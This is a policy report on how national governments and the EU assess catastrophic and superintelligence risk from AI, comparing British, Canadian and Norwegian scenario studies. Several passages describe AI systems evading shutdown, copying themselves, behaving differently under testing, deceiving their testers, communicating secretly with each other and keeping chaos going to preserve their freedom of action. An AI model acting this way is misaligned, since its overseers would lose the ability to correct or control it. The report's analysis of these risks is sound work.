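# How national governments and the EU assess catastrophic and superintelligence risk from AI

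## What counts as a government assessment of catastrophic AI risk

A national risk assessment is a government's written account of the disasters that could strike its country, usually with an estimate of how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. These assessments are routine, and the OECD's *National Risk Assessments* compares how twenty member countries carry them out. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) describes a broad range of dangers for businesses, charities and emergency planners. In July, officials added risks including cyber-attacks on water and police systems and a mass failure of IT systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. Individual agencies also publish assessments. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) has one that covers only health hazards and ranks respiratory infections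 with pandemic potential as the greatest threat.

Governments have done little assessment of this kind for very powerful AI. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked whether the next British register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem rather than a sudden emergency. A handful of official bodies have gone further, but in such different ways that it is not obvious which of their documents count as assessments.

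### Terms

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. The term includes systems that a company has built but not yet released, and government officials may not know what those systems can do.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights* (2025) notes that people often use the two words interchangeably. It defines AGI as AI at human level and superintelligence as anything above that, which is a lower bar than the usual one. Other officials describe the ability without using either word. In the most extreme scenario in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers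 on science, AI "outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks", which meets the usual definition of superintelligence or comes very close to it.

In US government documents, the term "superintelligence" no longer reliably refers to AI that surpasses humans. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page now uses the new term. The order applies the new name to whatever US law already defines as AI, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The existing definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence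 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), which would include a spam filter. So when NIST, the US standards agency, describes the field of its AI testing centre as "commercial SI systems" in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it means products such as chatbots and coding agents.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. An AI agent that deletes its owner's emails does not meet the second condition, because the owner can still switch it off. The Government Office for Science places such mishaps in one of its milder future scenarios. In a more severe scenario, rogue systems gather resources, coordinate large numbers of copies of themselves and evade shutdown.

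Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of building better AI systems. The same British study describes some futures in which AI speeds up AI research without taking it over, and others in which AI does a large part of the research but shortages of computing power and good data limit the gains. The worry is about the most extreme forms of self-improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a Federation of American Scientists briefing for US policymakers, reports that some analysts think self-guided improvement could produce systems vastly more capable than humans, which people might be unable to control.

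### Three routes to catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a national or global scale, such as mass death or lasting loss of human control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives its rough scale as several million deaths, or severe disruption to the world's social and political order. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity's long-term potential is destroyed.

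AI could lead to catastrophe in three main ways. People can misuse it, for example to help make a biological weapon. People can lose control of it, which could cause harm even if nobody intended any. Or harm can build up gradually through society and politics, without a single disastrous event.

Gradual harm is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it can happen while AI systems do exactly what their operators want. In one scenario from the Government Office for Science's study, AI systems are generally safe and follow instructions. People still approve the big decisions, but they overrule the AI less and less often and gradually lose influence over what happens. The Norwegian Board of Technology is concerned with a more political version, in which a state with superintelligence might no longer need to heed courts, opponents or voters. If companies held it instead, people's rights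 would in practice come to depend on the terms of a contract.

Not all official documents divide the subject this way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, uses the headings malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. Chin divides loss of control into a sudden form and a gradual one, and the gradual form overlaps heavily with slow social harm. Which of the three routes a government has examined matters more than the labels it uses. Misuse is the most familiar to officials because it involves criminals or enemies, whom police forces and intelligence agencies already know how to think about. A government can have studied AI-assisted hacking thoroughly without examining the other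 two routes at all.

### The steps of a risk assessment

Assessing any danger involves four tasks: identifying the hazard, describing how it would cause harm, estimating its likelihood and impact, and judging how prepared the country is. The methods chapter of the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) follows roughly this order. It covers identifying risks, assessing likelihood and assessing impact, then "expert challenge", and then the matrix that displays the results. Advice on preparedness is in a separate chapter.

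For the first two jobs, Chin borrows terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is the change of circumstances that releases it, and a consequence is what follows. In the case of biological weapons, the hazard is a model with advanced biological skills, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The model's skills harm nobody on their own and are also useful in medical research, so the assessor has to work out how the model could lead to a release. UKHSA does something comparable for each disease it covers by writing a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of events that is still plausible. The agency notes that these scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely.

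Engineers assessing flood risk have decades of river levels, know which streets flooded last time, and can count the pumps. Governments have no such record for the loss of control of a superintelligent system, because it has never happened. They can still identify the hazard fairly easily, since many people have described it, but the assessment becomes difficult in the middle of the process.

Without past cases, analysts must use theory, small incidents and laboratory tests to work out how an AI hazard could lead to harm, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they believe AI to be. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three camps: people who think AI is mostly hype, people who think it is a powerful but normal technology that institutions will absorb over decades, and people who expect superintelligence. Given the same evidence on AI-assisted hacking, the first camp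 thinks the concern is overblown, the second expects defences to spread and catch up, and the third expects autonomous attacks beyond human control in the near future. More flood data would settle a disagreement about floods, but it is much less clear what data would settle this one before a catastrophe.

The tools can also fit badly. National security analysts commonly treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, where "threat" means who would act and why. This works for terrorists and hostile states but much less well for loss of control, where the actor may be the AI system itself or there may be no identifiable actor. Chin therefore speaks of risk pathways instead of "threat modelling".

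Likelihood is even harder to assess, because there are no past cases to count. The Government Office for Science says that deep uncertainty differs from risk and that nobody can remove it by collecting more data or calculating probabilities, so it declines to say how likely any of its future scenarios is. That may be too strict, since forecasters do estimate probabilities for events that have never happened, and even an estimate with wide error bars can help someone choose between two budgets. But it would be a mistake to read such an estimate like a flood statistic, because it is based on judgement rather than a count of past events.

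Tests on existing models fill some of the gap, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

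### Assessments, strategies and regulations

An assessment describes what could happen and, where possible, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A strategy sets out what a government wants and how it plans to achieve it. A regulation requires somebody to do something. The three often appear in the same document and are easy to confuse because they all use the word "risk".

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 is clearly a strategy. The Department of Commerce, on its page *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "America's roadmap to win the race". The EU has a Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. According to Chin, the code lists four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code shows that European officials take loss of control seriously enough to want companies to examine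 it, but it does not give the officials' own view of how probable it is.

### Four tests for a document

Four tests sort the documents that remain.

Whether a document counts as a government assessment depends partly on who backs it. The strongest case is a document that a government has adopted as its own view. Next are reports by public bodies at arm's length from ministers, such as the Norwegian Board of Technology, which wrote its study with the country's human rights institution. Work that governments commission from outsiders is a weaker case. One example is the *International AI Safety Report*. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that tests frontier AI, helped run its secretariat, but it carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government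 that supported it. The weakest case is the report of an event that an official body only co-hosted. *AI National Security Scenarios*, for instance, is a workshop report whose main finding is that governments must prepare for the possible arrival of AGI or superintelligence within five years. This is advice to governments, and official co-hosting would not make it a government's own conclusion.

An assessment of catastrophic AI risk has to address harms that have not happened yet. A tally of last year's AI-enabled frauds, however good, does not count because it only records past harms.

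A document counts only if it covers loss of control or superintelligence by name. A general remark that AI brings risks is not enough, nor is a chapter on hacking. Since the American renaming, "Super Intelligence" on a title page is not enough either, because the text itself has to be about systems that surpass people or escape their control.

**Publicity.** Can anyone read it?

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not count as an assessment of catastrophic AI risk. It has very strong government backing and is public, but it fails on subject and only barely passes on outlook. An early paragraph says that advanced AI will "introduce new national security considerations". The order then gives instructions, many with deadlines of 30 or 60 days, to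 defend government networks, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and hire security specialists. The phrase "as these capabilities evolve" looks ahead slightly, but the order does not describe how things might go wrong and never mentions loss of control or superintelligence. It also does little to regulate AI developers, since its framework for them is voluntary and one clause says that section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of new models.

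*AI Scenarios 2030* counts as a government assessment of catastrophic AI risk. The Government Office for Science wrote it with AISI and the science ministry, and published it. The study looks to 2030 and briefly to 2040. Some of its scenarios include AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks, which is the usual definition of AGI, and it directly addresses operators losing control of their systems. The only complication is that ministers have not committed themselves to any of it. The first page carries the notice "This is not a statement of policy", although civil servants wrote the document and the government's chief scientific adviser hopes that every department will use it as a shared baseline.

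A document can also count as an assessment despite large gaps. The British paper covers only two of the four parts, identifying the hazards and describing the pathways in some detail. It deliberately omits likelihood. It also omits readiness, because its scenarios assume no action by the UK government so that departments can test their own plans against them.

### Secret assessments

Under the publicity test, finding no assessment from a country shows only that the searcher could find no published one, and some governments certainly keep risk assessments secret. The British register is the public version of a longer document, the National Security Risk Assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as internal and classified. In March 2026 the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in another written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, responded to a question about how adequate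 the modelling of frontier AI risk was. He said in part that AISI works with the national security community, whose papers the public does not normally see. Language can also limit what a searcher learns. The full Norwegian study is in Norwegian, and readers who don't know the language have only a summary.

It would be just as wrong to assume that a secret report on superintelligence exists. The clearest trace of classified work on AI is in Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold for special handling. The order does not call for a study of loss of control. Officials may share the results with AI developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn the government's assessment of its model while the public does not.

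## Scenario reports written by or with central governments

A scenario report describes several possible futures in enough detail that officials can test their plans against each one. The British and Canadian governments have used the technique to think about AI that surpasses people. Britain's Government Office for Science published a set of AI scenarios in 2023 and a new set in June 2026. Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day workshop in March 2025.

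### How a scenario exercise works

The method starts with a list of important factors that nobody can predict. For its 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science chose five: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries behave towards one another. It put each factor on a scale with a plausible but extreme outcome for 2030 at either end. The ends of the five scales can be combined in 32 ways, which is too many scenarios for ministers to read.

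To reduce the number of combinations, the office used a technique called morphological analysis, comparing outcomes in pairs and discarding combinations that made no sense. Ten outcomes on five lines gave 40 pairs to judge. For example, a world in which AI cannot finish a long task unaided yet runs most large companies would presumably be ruled out. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The office then wrote up each of the five as a story.

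For the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption, because AI could be widely adopted without putting many people out of work. This made six uncertainties, each scored from one to five, which the office combined into five scenarios along three paths. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows down. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it continues until AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, leading systems outperform human experts at nearly everything from 2029 onwards. The scores are relative, so even the lowest capability score means AI substantially better than what existed in mid-2026.

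Officials then ask what each future would require of the state, which they can do without knowing which future is more likely. For example, a retraining scheme funded by a tax on company profits would probably cope in Slow Burn, where AI mainly replaces junior staff who do routine work. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of office workers by 2030 and most of the profits go overseas, so the scheme would have many more applicants and less money.

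### Why scenarios yield no probabilities

Even if the office gave its scenarios probabilities, the numbers would be hard to use, because probabilities add up to 100% only across outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility. The scenarios overlap, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of several or move from one to another. They also leave out many possibilities, since in 2023 the office discarded 27 of its 32 combinations, including several coherent ones.

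Another problem is that each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true in full. If a scenario had six independent parts, each with a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all six happening would be one in 64. The harm could still be more likely than that, because it might require only two of the six parts.

The Government Office for Science also chooses its scenarios for usefulness. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the full write-up of the 2023 exercise, says the office "deliberately avoided including any scenarios that are largely benign or favourable", so the number of bad outcomes in the set doesn't indicate how likely they are. In 2026 the office added Augmented Growth, an economic boom with mostly secure AI, to give a more balanced picture, which raised the share of broadly favourable scenarios from none to one in five.

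Finally, the British scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government, so a probability assigned to them would not account for how the government might respond to them.

### The British scenarios of 2023

The British government published the Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* in October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, two other papers came out at the same time. One covered frontier AI's existing capabilities and its risks, including misuse and loss of control. The other looked at generative AI up to 2025 and drew partly on intelligence assessments.

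The Government Office for Science researched the paper between April and September 2023 and consulted more than 50 experts. Like the 2026 edition, the paper carries a notice that it is not government policy. At the time, "frontier AI" mostly meant foundation models, the very large neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

All five of its scenarios lead up to 2030. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, developers release highly capable and autonomous open-source systems, and accidents and misuse cause serious harm. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, technology firms control systems that are good at narrow tasks, businesses use them to replace staff, and the public turns against AI. In AI "Wild West", many moderately capable systems are spread among many users, including authoritarian states and criminals, and the authorities struggle to keep up. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a company launches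 a system that may be AGI, and people quickly come to rely on it, although it is too general to test for every use. In AI Disappoints, progress is modest and investors start looking for other opportunities.

City AM's *No10*, a news story from the week before the summit, quotes a government paper as finding "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. The threat could arise if people misused the AI, failed to control it, or built it with goals they did not intend. Experts at the Government Office for Science thought such a threat "highly unlikely". It would require AI to outpace the measures against it and stop people from switching it off.

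"Highly unlikely" expresses a probability without a number or a date, so nobody can check it. In the key findings of the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science offers no such reassurance and writes that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". The two statements are compatible, since a harm can be both possible and very unlikely, but a minister who read only the summaries would get a different impression from each edition.

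### How the 2023 assumptions compare with late 2026

The list of uncertainties has held up better than the scenarios. After reviewing the list for the new edition, the office left it almost unchanged but rewrote all the supporting evidence.

AI agents arrived sooner than the 2023 scenarios assumed. In one of them, Unpredictable Advanced AI, highly autonomous systems appear in the late 2020s. The Government Office for Science now cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, of the length of software task that leading models can complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The office cautions that the measurements cover one structured kind of work, and that succeeding half the time is some way from being reliable.

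The AI Disappoints scenario looks furthest from what has happened so far. Capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. A slump could still come before 2030, and the office's new Slow Burn scenario includes one in 2028. But it would differ from the disappointment the experts had in mind in 2023, because investors would be pulling out of a technology that already writes software.

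The 2023 stories also depend mostly on systems that a company has already launched. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". A scenario that begins at launch would miss those risks. The paper adds that rapid progress has outpaced several practices used to oversee frontier systems.

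The institute's claim that some practices are falling behind resembles one of the 2023 conditions for an existential threat, that AI should outpace the measures against it. The claim is much weaker, because it doesn't say that every defence is failing. But the institute's assessment has since moved closer to that condition. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that, at the end of November, the institute warned that nobody has reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems.

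The government was also slow to publish the full 2023 report, which is dated January 2024 but was not released until April 2025. The Government Office for Science had warned that experts had developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly, in time for the summit, and that parts might soon be out of date. A fifteen-month delay matters more for AI than it would for a study of flooding, because one important measure in the field doubles every few months.

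A September 2026 warning that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent AI within five years does not belong with these official scenarios. Alerta Digital's *Expertos del Gobierno británico alertan de que la humanidad podría perder el* (2026) attributes the warning to "British government experts" in its headline, but the story names the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The institute's researchers described loss of control as one possible course of events, not a forecast, according to the Kyrgyz news site K-News' *Люди могут потерять контроль над ИИ в ближайшие 5 лет* (2026).

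### The Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted about 30 people in Ottawa to discuss what the next generations of AI might mean for national security. Participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. Staff from the government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, led two of the discussion groups. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota of CIGI wrote up the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*, which CIGI published in 2026.

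They used three uncertainties. AI capabilities could follow any of five paths, from a stall to exponential growth. People might or might not be able to control advanced AI. The frontier could have many developers, about two, or only one. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, and workshop participants chose five of them.

| Scenario for 2030 | What AI is like | Main danger | Suggested response |
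|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026, but easier to control | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| 2. Precarious Precipice | Very capable, still short of AGI, mostly controllable | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| 3a. Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people control | War between their owners | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
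| 3b. Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people control | Worldwide tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
| 4. Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody controls | Human extinction or permanent loss of power | Cooperate to prevent anyone building it |

(ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota think could become more capable than all of humanity combined.)

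The selection deliberately favours extreme scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments have neglected the fastest and most dangerous futures, so a day spent on them is more useful than a day spent on familiar ones. That is sensible for a workshop, but it means superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios for reasons unrelated to its likelihood.

The Canadian report also skips AGI, on the grounds that the owner of the first human-level system could run many fast copies of it day and night to develop better AI, so superintelligence would follow almost at once. Two of the five British scenarios instead describe a world in which AI matches most people at most tasks but has not advanced far beyond that by 2030. In Augmented Growth, a shortage of computing power is one reason people stay involved in most work. Copies of an AI need chips and electricity, and how quickly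 AGI leads to superintelligence depends a lot on the supply of both. If the gap between AGI and superintelligence lasts ten years, most of the policy problems of the 2030s will arise in the period that the Canadian report leaves out.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota think human control of superintelligence "seems highly unlikely", at least if it comes soon. They argue that control methods are not on track to be ready in time, that current models already show some tendency to deceive the people testing them, and that a weaker mind may never be able to reliably control a much stronger one. They mention possible solutions, such as scalable oversight, in which people use a modest AI they trust to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. Other researchers want to build AI that can give advice but cannot act on its own. No one has shown whether either approach would work for superintelligence.

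The workshop considered controllable superintelligence anyway, because some companies and politicians are aiming for it. Hypercompetition is useful because it illustrates how superintelligence could be dangerous even if it were controlled. Two powers with obedient superintelligences might reach a stable standoff, especially if their systems honestly advised them that peace was in their interest. The dangerous period comes before that, when each side fears that the other is about to pull ahead.

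#### The five-year finding

The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years. Elsewhere in the report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that the time left could be as short as one or two years. As evidence they cite AI companies' statements, prediction markets, whistleblowers and independent experts, but they note that companies may have reasons to exaggerate.

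They argue that having no plan would be irresponsible even if the chance of superintelligence within five years were only 5%. If a catastrophe has probability p and would cost L, and preparation would avert a fraction r of that loss, then preparation is worthwhile on average as long as it costs less than p × r × L. With a 5% chance of catastrophe and preparation that averts a tenth of the harm, a government should be willing to spend up to 0.5% of what the catastrophe would cost, which is a huge sum if the loss is on the scale of a whole society.

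The 5% argument is a strong but limited reply to officials who want certainty before they act. Its difficulty is r, because preparations may not reduce the risk. An arms-control treaty that the United States and China both ignored would avert nothing, however great the danger, and some preparations could make things worse by speeding up a race. The argument therefore supports having a plan, but it doesn't help a government choose one.

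#### Whose views these are

The report's opinions are its authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the views of CIGI or its board. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text does not necessarily represent all of them or their organisations. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers cannot tell whether a given point came from an intelligence officer or from someone who sells AI.

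The scenarios came from a background paper that participants received beforehand, so they were mostly responding to scenarios rather than inventing them. The most ambitious recommendation is that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. That would be a remarkable position for the Canadian government to take, but the report shows only that the prime minister's department thought the subject worth a day of its officials' time. Most governments have publicly shown less interest than that.

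### Working one scenario through to decisions

Unlike the British office, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest what governments should do in each of their scenarios. Precarious Precipice is the most useful one to examine in detail, because much of it has already happened. In this scenario, AI agents in 2030 can finish tasks in fields such as coding that would take a human expert several hours or days. By METR's measure, leading models could already complete such tasks about half the time in February 2026.

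In this scenario AI greatly speeds up AI research, but the remaining problems get harder, and progress towards AGI stalls on a few key abilities. Experts disagree about whether AI is slowing down or about to accelerate. Economic growth is very high and uneven, and companies and countries that hold back from using AI soon fall behind. The world is one scientific advance away from AGI, and nobody knows whether that advance will take a month or twenty years.

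A government in this position needs to know when the advance has happened. The signs would appear inside a few companies, in how much of the research AI does and how well unreleased models perform, so officials would need to see those models before the public does. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to "monitor, verify and control AI research" for this reason. Britain would struggle to do so today. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of controls on how companies train AI and use it internally. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for them.

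Someone also has to decide in advance what would count as an alarm. If officials wait until they see the data, they will argue about what it means while the research carries on. A threshold might be a certain share of AI research done without people, or a model that repeatedly hides what it is doing from its testers. The science behind such thresholds is young. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, has sections on assessing the risk of loss of control, testing systems and predicting their effects, but it contains no scenarios. A government that wanted a threshold this year would have to pick one before that research is finished.

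The same committee lists the power to stop AI companies among those Britain lacks, a month after the government announced new protections in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But a power to stop British companies would not do much on its own, since most frontier AI comes from the United States and China. Britain or Canada would have to respond to a warning largely through diplomacy, deciding what to ask of Washington and Beijing, what to offer in return, and how to check that everyone has complied. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the leading powers refuse to cooperate, other countries should draft agreements that those powers could join later.

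The report names nuclear launch, critical infrastructure and personal companionship as areas where governments might want to limit the ordinary use of AI. Each limit means giving up some of the benefits of AI. For example, a country that keeps people in charge of its power grid may pay more for electricity than a neighbour that does not. If every country drops its limits to avoid such losses, all of them will hand more control to AI than any of them wanted to. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that one country may not be able to keep a sensible limit without an international agreement.

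Governments need to decide how to handle open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, before they are released, because nobody can recall them afterwards. In Precarious Precipice, people around the world have capable models that they could upgrade to AGI with a little more work once the missing advance is known. A government might accept that risk for the sake of competition and lower prices, as many do now, but the risk would be permanent.

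Some of these decisions depend more than others on the scenario being right. Access to unreleased models and rules for reporting incidents would be useful in every one of the Canadian and British scenarios, and would be a fairly small burden in the less dramatic ones. Limits on AI in nuclear command are similar. A pause in AI research is much riskier. It might prevent a catastrophe if AGI were one step away, but if progress had stalled for good, it would delay better medicine and cheaper energy by years with no catastrophe to prevent. A government that does not know which of these situations it is in has good reason to legislate for access first, and to negotiate the terms of a pause, including what would end it, while there is still time.

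## Foresight bodies, research centres and observatories

Some of the frankest public writing about superintelligence comes from organisations that governments fund but do not direct. Parliamentary technology assessment offices study new technology for legislators. The Netherlands has one, and the Rathenau Instituut's *Our foreign partners* (2021) counts at least 22 others worldwide. Public research centres employ scientists to advise officials. Observatories track policies, incidents or risks, and some are private organisations with no official role.

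### Who pays and who appoints

Norway's government set up the Norwegian Board of Technology in 1999, after parliament asked for an independent adviser modelled on a Danish one. Members of parliament cannot sit on the board because "one should not give advice to oneself", according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* by EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices. By contrast, the European Parliament's technology assessment panel, STOA, consists of members of that parliament.

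The Norwegian Board's 15 members come mostly from universities and business. The cabinet, formally the King in Council, appoints them for up to four years and can reappoint them once, according to the Norwegian Board of Technology's *The council and council members*. The government funds the Board, but the Research Council of Norway supervises it, which EPTA describes as a way to ensure the Board's independence. The Board chooses its own projects, so it did not need a minister's approval to start work on superintelligence.

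A ministry would find such a study harder to publish, mainly because readers treat a ministry's scenarios as hints of its plans. If the Norwegian justice ministry described a 2030 in which police used superintelligence to step in before people committed crimes, journalists would ask whether it was planning such a law. A foreign ministry would hesitate to write that American and Chinese trade pressure had severely weakened Europe's AI rules. The Board's study includes both ideas. The Board's work doesn't commit anyone to a policy, and because it draws on public literature, the Board has little to clear with the security services.

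Independence also leaves a body like this small and fairly easy to abolish. An older profile by EPTA puts the Board's budget at about 11 million kroner a year, roughly a million euros, and an evaluation summarised by the Norwegian Board of Technology refers to its broad mandate and scarce resources. In an October opinion piece, *Teknologirådet bør legges ned*, Frisch (2026) calls for the Board to be closed and suggests that a Board of Technology in 1905 would probably have tried to stop the founding of Norsk Hydro, now one of Norway's largest industrial companies. Denmark set a precedent when it stopped funding its own board as a public body. That board now operates as a foundation.

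### The Norwegian study of superintelligence

*Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights* came out in December 2025. The Board (Teknologirådet in Norwegian) wrote it with Norway's national human rights institution (NIM), a public body that answers to parliament. The full Norwegian text (Teknologirådet and NIM, 2025) contains four stories set in 2030, each with a legal analysis of what would happen to people's rights.

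The Board and NIM sorted their scenarios by who controls the technology: companies, states, global institutions or nobody. The design is simpler than the British one, which combined six uncertainties, and it keeps almost everything else fixed. In all four scenarios, AI improves until a runaway cycle of AI improving AI (an intelligence explosion) produces superintelligence by 2030. The United States and China lead the AI race. The laws are ones that existed or were on the political agenda in 2025, and each scenario includes a part for Norway.

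Superintelligence by 2030 is therefore an assumption, and the Board and NIM give no probability for it. They cite other people's estimates, such as a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that put the chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. They also describe the opposing view of computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect practical bottlenecks to slow AI down and think that talk of superintelligence distracts from problems such as data security and concentrated power. They add that companies use hype to raise money and critics use it to draw attention to their warnings.

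#### If companies are in control

In one scenario, American and Chinese companies sell superintelligent agents to governments, firms and individuals. Norway buys access, and at first hospital queues shrink and councils use less energy. But the agents run in foreign data centres, and when officials ask why a system made a mistake, the companies reply that they supply the technology "as is". Some Norwegians want Europe to build its own systems, while others doubt it could ever catch up.

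International law requires the Norwegian state to protect human rights in Norway, but the state would not control the superintelligence. The companies that did would have no direct human rights obligations. If a Norwegian wanted to challenge one of the system's decisions, the reasons for it would be company property, and Norwegian courts would have no jurisdiction over the system. Politicians would depend on foreign superintelligence even to work out the effects of their own bills.

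The Board and NIM also expect a new kind of class division. Companies would develop treatments and schooling for people who can offer money or data in return, and people without access to AI career tools would have almost no chance of getting a job.

#### If states are in control

In this scenario, Norway spends part of its sovereign wealth fund on a national AI company. It gets advanced models and hardware from leading technology firms in exchange for access to Norwegian data centres. By 2030, a Norwegian superintelligence helps the government with budgets, emergency planning, energy policy and welfare.

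People get better and cheaper health care, and the state shares the benefits more evenly than companies would, but it also watches everyone. Hostile states use their own superintelligences to meddle in elections, which gives the government a reason to claim emergency powers and suspend some rights (derogation, in legal terms). The cabinet, the police and the armed forces gain power relative to parliament and the courts. Citizens learn which opinions look suspicious and avoid them. There is an AI regulator and an ethics council, but people find it increasingly hard to overrule the system's recommendations.

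#### If the world shares control

American and Chinese intelligence agencies discover that their two countries' superintelligences have been communicating without human involvement. Soon afterwards, both systems make identical, unexplained research breakthroughs using confidential data from both countries. Alarmed, the great powers negotiate. They set up a World AI Control Panel, agree to slow down and partly roll back the most advanced models, and forbid the systems to take certain actions, such as changing their own code or taking over military capabilities, without human involvement.

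This scenario is the best for human rights. Countries keep considerable freedom to set stricter rules at home, and the Nordic countries might build a joint "social democratic superintelligence" that no single government controls. Courts could still review decisions. The Board and NIM think that life in Norway could resemble the present, with better public services.

#### If nobody is in control

In this scenario, open and leaked models spread until thousands of universities, criminals, activists and spy agencies run their own superintelligent agents. One system develops an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, and people on hidden web forums use the same model to make resistant bacteria. Rich people buy private protection and abandon the state, and groups with the strongest systems demand sovereignty for their own small territories. Some researchers in the story claim that the AI systems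 are deliberately maintaining the chaos to preserve their freedom of action.

The Board and NIM compare this world to the philosophers' state of nature, in which force replaces law. It develops gradually, as holding back seems at each stage to sacrifice too much security or growth. By the time governments see the danger, they can no longer act on it.

#### How well the argument holds up

The Board and NIM see problems in both the company and state scenarios. If a company controls superintelligence, Norwegians cannot vote out or sue whoever is in charge, so the Board and NIM conclude that control must rest with someone who has legal obligations, which in practice means a state. But a state with superintelligence could become too powerful for its own parliament and courts to restrain. The two bodies propose spreading power, keeping decisions open to checking, enforcing the law and cooperating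 internationally. These aims are reasonable, but the two bodies do not say which laws need changing or who should act first.

In their most hopeful scenario, the world creates a global superintelligence with the powers of a court to keep powerful or deviant systems in check. The study doesn't explain how people would control this superintelligence, which is the hardest problem. The Canadian workshop's report considered human control of superintelligence highly unlikely if it came soon. If that is right, the global overseer could itself go wrong. The scenario also depends on luck at the start, when intelligence agencies catch two systems cleverer than any human and the systems don't stop people from rolling them back.

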